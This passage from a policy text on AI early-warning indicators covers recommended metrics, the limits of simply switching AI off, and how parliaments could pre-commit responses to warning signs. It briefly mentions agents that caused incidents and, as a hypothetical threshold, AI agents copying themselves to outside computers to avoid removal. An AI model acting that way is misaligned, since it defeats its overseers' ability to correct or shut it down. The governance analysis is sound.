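Two of the researchers suggested that another sign would be companies starting to keep their best models to themselves to gain an advantage in research. If that happened, outsiders would lose sight of most of the other signs just when they needed them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that nobody has real-time indicators that would give early warning of a rapid gain in capabilities. It recommends that companies record how many experiments AI agents run and for how long, how much of the code they write, how often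 they make errors and what kinds of problems people give them. It also recommends standardized tests, summaries of how close models are to dangerous thresholds, and figures on how widely agents are used in safety-critical work. Companies are best placed to collect most of these data, though outsiders would need access to check them.

Even good indicators won't help if nobody acts on them. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, suggested that people would notice a dangerous AI and switch it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker has advised simply not building one. Swoboda and colleagues reply that people would have to recognize the danger in time and then agree not to build the system, and they doubt that either would happen. AI models have developed abilities that nobody predicted, and researchers studying how a model works can arrive at a plausible but wrong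 explanation. As for agreement, no leading AI company joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023.

Companies can sometimes stop, as OpenAI did when it paused some of its training in 2026, but that was after its agents had caused incidents. An early-warning system requires people to act before incidents happen, when the evidence is weaker and rivals are still working. A parliament could make this easier by deciding in advance how to respond to each warning sign. For example, if independent evaluators found that AI agents could copy themselves to outside computers and avoid removal, the parliament's TA office would have to produce scenarios within a few months, and a ministry would have to prepare specific safeguards. People would then argue about the threshold before they knew which side the result would favour.

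The signs people watch for also depend on which vision they have in mind. Someone who expects AI to improve itself suddenly will watch how well it writes code, while someone who expects society to become dependent on it gradually will want to know how many hospitals could still treat patients if their AI systems failed. An interpreter can point out when a list of indicators covers only one of these futures, and hospital staff may be able to suggest how to measure dependence.
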